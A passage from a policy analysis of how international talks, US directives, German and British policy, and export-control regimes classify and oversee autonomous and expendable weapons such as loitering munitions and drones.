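The draft also contains no duty to assess the damage after each strike; states concentrated on what people do before impact. It requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated IHL, but these help only if somebody notices the incident. This is hard to reconcile with the argument's fourth premise, that oversight requires assessment and correction, at least as a description of what states have been willing to put in writing.

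According to the ICRC, the July draft from the United Nations talks required the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The word "traceable" was later removed. The traceability requirement would have applied to both reusable and single-use weapons, but its removal matters more for single-use ones. Engineers could probably have met it for a reusable drone by reading the drone's memory after it landed. For a single-use munition without a communications link, they might have had to add a transmitter or a recorder that survives the explosion.

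### What states and campaigners want

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of a mine. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

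For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To show why, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. An operator watching through a camera might notice the change, but a munition that has been searching for two hours without a communications link would not receive that information.

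This restriction would allow the Harpy to hunt military radars but prevent a munition from searching for civilian lorries that the enemy has borrowed. It would also prevent weapons from searching for some lawful targets, such as a bridge that an army is using. Armies would lose little, because a person can choose the bridge and send a weapon to its coordinates.

Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch also supports a ban on targeting people, but advised states to adopt the September text first and leave such additions for treaty negotiations.

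Türkiye accepted the text and opposes a binding treaty. Its delegate said that the report creates no new obligations, and that the wording on control does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised. A searching munition launched with a profile, an area and a time limit would fit that description. The delegate added that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data, which outside investigators might want after a mistaken strike.

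Russia agrees that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. Leaving the method to each state is a problem because one army may regard drawing a box on a map as control, while another insists on a live video feed.

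The United States has preferred non-binding rules. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch also names the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the September text. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, so its account is not neutral, but Austria's delegate gave a similar one at the preparatory meeting, complaining that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The delegate did not name those delegations.

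### Two more years of talks

By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its members, according to Human Rights Watch. Before the Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

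The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the expert group can also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

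The mandate goes further than earlier ones. In 2021 the parties agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, with ten days of meetings the following year. The 2023 mandate was to produce elements of an instrument, and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disagreements.

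States that want faster progress could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They might well have enough support, since the ICRC counts 163 states that backed an October resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote. No single government could block such a treaty, and its supporters could restore the ban on targeting people or the requirement for traceability. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Russia, which launches thousands of one-way attack drones, calls discussion in other forums counterproductive and has stayed out of both the mine ban and the cluster munitions treaty.

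## How national policies and export rules classify expendable drones

The Geneva talks could take another two years to produce any new instrument, so states still govern these weapons mainly through their own policies and export rules. Those rules may treat an expendable drone as ammunition or an aircraft. Soldiers draw ammunition from a store, fire it and order more. An aircraft usually has a maintenance file and a qualified pilot, and if it crashes, somebody has to explain why. The classification can therefore affect who may fly the drone, what records exist and how closely anyone examines its loss, but not necessarily who may decide to use force.

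### Homing missiles and searching weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies mostly the same rules to ammunition and aircraft. The January 2023 version, the Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers armed aircraft and vehicles as well as guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An American equivalent of the Harpy would go through the same process as a reusable drone with the same software.

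The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, unlike an autonomous one, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive classifies homing missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch, provided that their crews follow suitable procedures. These must maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can find a target, when it switches on. If a seeker switches on 60 seconds after launch and covers a circle with a radius of 300 metres, a tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour will have travelled 500 metres by then. It may have left the circle, and another vehicle may have entered. The crew can reduce this risk by firing from closer or waiting until the tank stops. The directive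 sets no minimum probability, so the boundary between a homing missile and a searching weapon depends partly on how carefully the crew works.

Like the Geneva text, the directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class of targets, but it leaves open what happens if the group scatters during the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that letting a swarm search for scattered tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgement. That seems right if other tanks could be in the area.

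The directive does treat munitions differently in two places. It exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic FPV drone that a soldier steers into a truck would seem to qualify. A reusable quadcopter that a soldier uses to drop a grenade on the truck is a remotely operated armed platform, which the directive is meant to cover. The quadcopter might have to meet rules on testing and operator controls that don't apply to the FPV drone. The directive also exempts mines, so a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle could be exempt if the Pentagon classed it as a mine.

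### Weapons that need senior approval

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that no other US policy does. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

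| Weapon | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Munition that searches an area for any enemy radar | Yes |
| Homing missile fired at a tank the crew has selected | No |
| Loitering munition that always waits for an operator to select the target | No |
| Loitering munition with an autonomous mode that crews usually leave off | Yes |
| Supervised interceptor drones defending a staffed base against a drone swarm | No |

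The exemption for interceptors covers attacks on equipment but not on people, and it requires that an operator be able to stop the engagement. It applies equally to reusable guns and single-use interceptors.

Some weapons are hard to classify because their operators don't use all of their software's abilities. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that an operator still has to decide whether to attack. Such a drone needs senior approval if it has an autonomous mode, even if no one plans to use that mode. But the exemption from senior approval depends on whether the drone has a mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously, so a drone with capable software and no such mode may not need approval. Officials must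 document their use of an exemption, but the public may never see the document.

Senior approval covers a type of weapon and doesn't limit how many units launch together. The Pentagon would review a munition once whether it bought 20 or 20,000, although a software fault could affect all of them. This matters more as purchases grow, and *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a plan to buy vast numbers of cheap, disposable drones alongside a smaller number of expensive ones.

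A new version of a weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. The definition of "substantially" matters because nobody could hold a senior review for every daily software update. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

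### When an attack cannot go as planned

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within limits on time, area and other conditions that are consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A munition without a data link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. The directive doesn't specify what a single-use munition should then do with its warhead.

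Losing the data link doesn't automatically trigger this rule. A munition with terminal guidance can still hit its operator's chosen target within the approved time and area, so it may continue. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A munition with no receiver would have to rely on its own checks to disengage or deactivate, and the fault that caused the behaviour might affect those checks too.

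The directive doesn't require anyone to assess the damage after each strike, whether or not the weapon survives. But before approving a weapon for fielding, the officials must verify that testing has shown engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. They must also check that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes that could contribute to failures. Engineers can correct single-use munitions still in storage this way, but only if someone learns what the earlier ones did, and the directive doesn't require each munition to send back or store a record.

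### Pressure to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text. It must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Through the end of 2029, Congress also requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

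The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and "outcomes" and to take corrective action. This is close to the argument's fourth premise, that oversight requires assessment and correction. A munition that searches for targets without a communications link could not meet that definition by itself. A force could meet it if "system" also covers the observers who see the result and the crew that decides whether to launch another.

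CSIS similarly argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. If that software runs on the ground, its records can survive the strike. This helps less when the munition selects its target on board.

A draft law from the Senate Armed Services Committee would be stricter than the directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene in or end an attack, and record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like the deleted Geneva wording on traceability, the record-keeping rule would be harder to meet for single-use munitions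 than for reusable drones. The committee finished the draft in June 2026, but both houses of Congress would still have to pass it.

Testing capacity may also fall short of what the rules require. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.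 Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey wasn't specifically about expendable drones, so it doesn't show that expendable drones have worse oversight than reusable ones.

### Small drones as consumables

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a July memorandum, the Pentagon's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and that the military should categorise them as consumable. The change covers Groups 1 and 2, the American military's classes for drones weighing up to 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms).

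The new category depends on a drone's size, not on whether it explodes. A reusable reconnaissance quadcopter now counts as a consumable, while a one-way attack drone the size of a Shahed-136, which weighs about 200 kilograms, is too heavy for the two groups in the category, even though it can be used only once.

The previous label, "durable", had discouraged soldiers from using the drones. Breaking Defense reported in October 2024 that some hesitated to switch on small drones, because losing one to a flat battery or a tree branch could lead to an investigation into lost property. An officer quoted by the same outlet now plans the supply of FPV drones much as the army plans mortar and artillery ammunition, by estimating how many a particular attack will need.

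Besides changing procurement and accounting, the memorandum removed small drones from older tracking systems, let units fly and train without the usual approvals, and allowed them to test non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. These changes don't transfer the decision to use force, and the permission to test autonomous drones doesn't extend to lethal ones. Whether Directive 3000.09 applies depends on how a weapon selects its targets, so relabelling an armed drone as consumable doesn't exempt it. The Pentagon still cited the memorandum a year later, in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).

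Classifying drones as expendable could indirectly strengthen or weaken oversight. Operators who can practise without fear of a property investigation may get better at recognising civilians and aborting in time. But an investigation into a missing drone creates a record of where it went, and a unit that writes the drone off may never discover that it drifted into a village. A force could avoid losing this information by tracking expendable drones by serial number, as the US military does with Javelin and Stinger missiles, even though each missile can be fired only once.

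### Germany's two decisions

German politicians argued for more than eight years about arming reusable drones. In 2013 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions before buying combat-capable drones. In June 2018 parliament's budget committee approved a lease of unarmed Israeli Heron TP drones for nearly €900 million. The Social Democrats again blocked arming the drones in December 2020. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans argued that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin.

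The next German coalition rejected extrajudicial killing and accepted armed drones only if binding rules governed their use. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved about €150 million to arm the Heron TP. The defence ministry's principles limited the drones to lawful, authorised missions and required a person to decide on each use of a weapon.

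Loitering munitions took much less time. In April 2025 the ministry moved to buy some for trials. In February 2026 the budget committee approved initial orders of roughly €270 million each from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, partly to equip a brigade in Lithuania. It also capped later orders from each company at €1 billion, well below what the ministry had planned. Helsing says a human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions on its HX-2 munition. "On the loop" is a weaker condition than requiring a person to decide on each shot.

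Both purchases went to the same committee, because German military contracts worth more than €25 million need its approval, so the formal procedure doesn't explain the difference. Politicians may have worried less about the new weapons partly because they looked like ammunition. But the war in Ukraine had also changed opinion, and the dispute over the Heron TP had already settled whether German forces could use armed drones at all. The earlier debate was about distant missions like the one in Afghanistan and was influenced by American targeted killings, while the munitions were meant for defending NATO territory.

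The Heron TP faced much longer scrutiny than munitions whose operators may lose contact with them before impact. This is still odd from the point of view of oversight, because the Heron TP's crew watches a live picture and can bring the aircraft home with its weapons unused.

### British doctrine

A 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence defined an unmanned aircraft as "normally recoverable" and excluded cruise missiles. Loitering munitions fit that definition poorly, although some can land if they find no target. Britain developed its own loitering munition, Fire Shadow, for the Royal Artillery, but it never entered regular service.

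Britain's 2022 policy on military AI doesn't distinguish between single-use and reusable systems when it discusses human control. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A searching munition or a reusable aircraft could therefore comply without a data link if the limits on its area, duration and target profile were strict enough.

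### Range and payload in export controls

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among 35 states, coordinates export controls on systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It applies the same thresholds to drones and cruise missiles, so exporters don't have to decide whether an expendable drone is more like a missile or an aircraft.

Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting them. A drone that can fly 300 kilometres but carries less normally falls under Category II, where each government decides case by case. Exporters also have to consider whether a drone could carry a heavier payload if it took less fuel. This trade-off cannot move a Shahed-136 into Category I, because the whole drone weighs far less than 500 kilograms.

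Range means the one-way distance a drone can fly at its most fuel-efficient speed and height, ignoring any limit from the data link. A reconnaissance drone that flies 200 kilometres out and 200 back therefore has a range of at least 400 kilometres, because the definition assumes it does not return. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, so it reaches the 300-kilometre threshold if it averages 111 kilometres per hour. The Harop can fly for nine hours, so it would need to average only 33 kilometres per hour, far slower than it actually flies.

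The range and payload thresholds have little to do with how well people can supervise a weapon. Adding an abort command, improving the data link or removing it doesn't change a munition's category. A government can still consider human control when it decides on a licence, but it can't assess that control from the range and payload figures.

The United States has loosened its export policy for large reusable drones. In 2020 it decided to treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removed the presumption against selling the Reaper. Cruise missiles stayed under the old policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review exports of advanced drones more like exports of crewed aircraft. A large drone can therefore be easier to export if it is classed as an aircraft rather than a cruise missile, even though the regime's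 own thresholds haven't changed.

### Missiles in the UN Register

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, is a voluntary system in which governments report their imports and exports of major weapons. One category covers combat aircraft, including armed drones, and another covers missiles and missile launchers. The missile category includes rockets and missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres, and "remotely piloted vehicles" with the same characteristics.

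That wording suits a long-range loitering munition better than the aircraft category, which covers drones that engage targets by "employing" missiles, bombs or other weapons. A Harop is closer to a missile than to a drone that employs one, such as a Reaper. But a government could argue that the Harop employs its built-in warhead, so two governments might report the same sale in different categories.

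| Weapon | MTCR | UN Register |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | Below the range threshold | Possibly a missile; range is 30 km with an extended antenna |
| Harop | Category II | Probably a missile |
| Shahed-136 | Category II | Probably a missile |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Category I, though US policy now treats it less strictly | Armed drone |

The 25-kilometre limit is hard to apply to the Switchblade because the Register doesn't specify whether to count range added by ground equipment, such as the extended antenna. Most FPV drones have ranges below the limit, so they fall outside the missile category.

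The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 uses similar categories and binds the states that have joined. They must assess the risks of exporting ammunition for the listed weapons, but their annual reports need to cover only the weapons themselves. If a government classed a loitering munition as ammunition, it might have to assess the sale but not have to report it.

A report to the Register also wouldn't normally show how a munition selects its targets. A government that sold 500 Harops could list them as 500 missiles, with or without the model name. The Register focuses on international transfers, and governments choose whether to report what they buy from their own factories. The millions of FPV drones that Ukraine and Russia build for themselves would therefore be largely missing, even if all of them could fly 25 kilometres.
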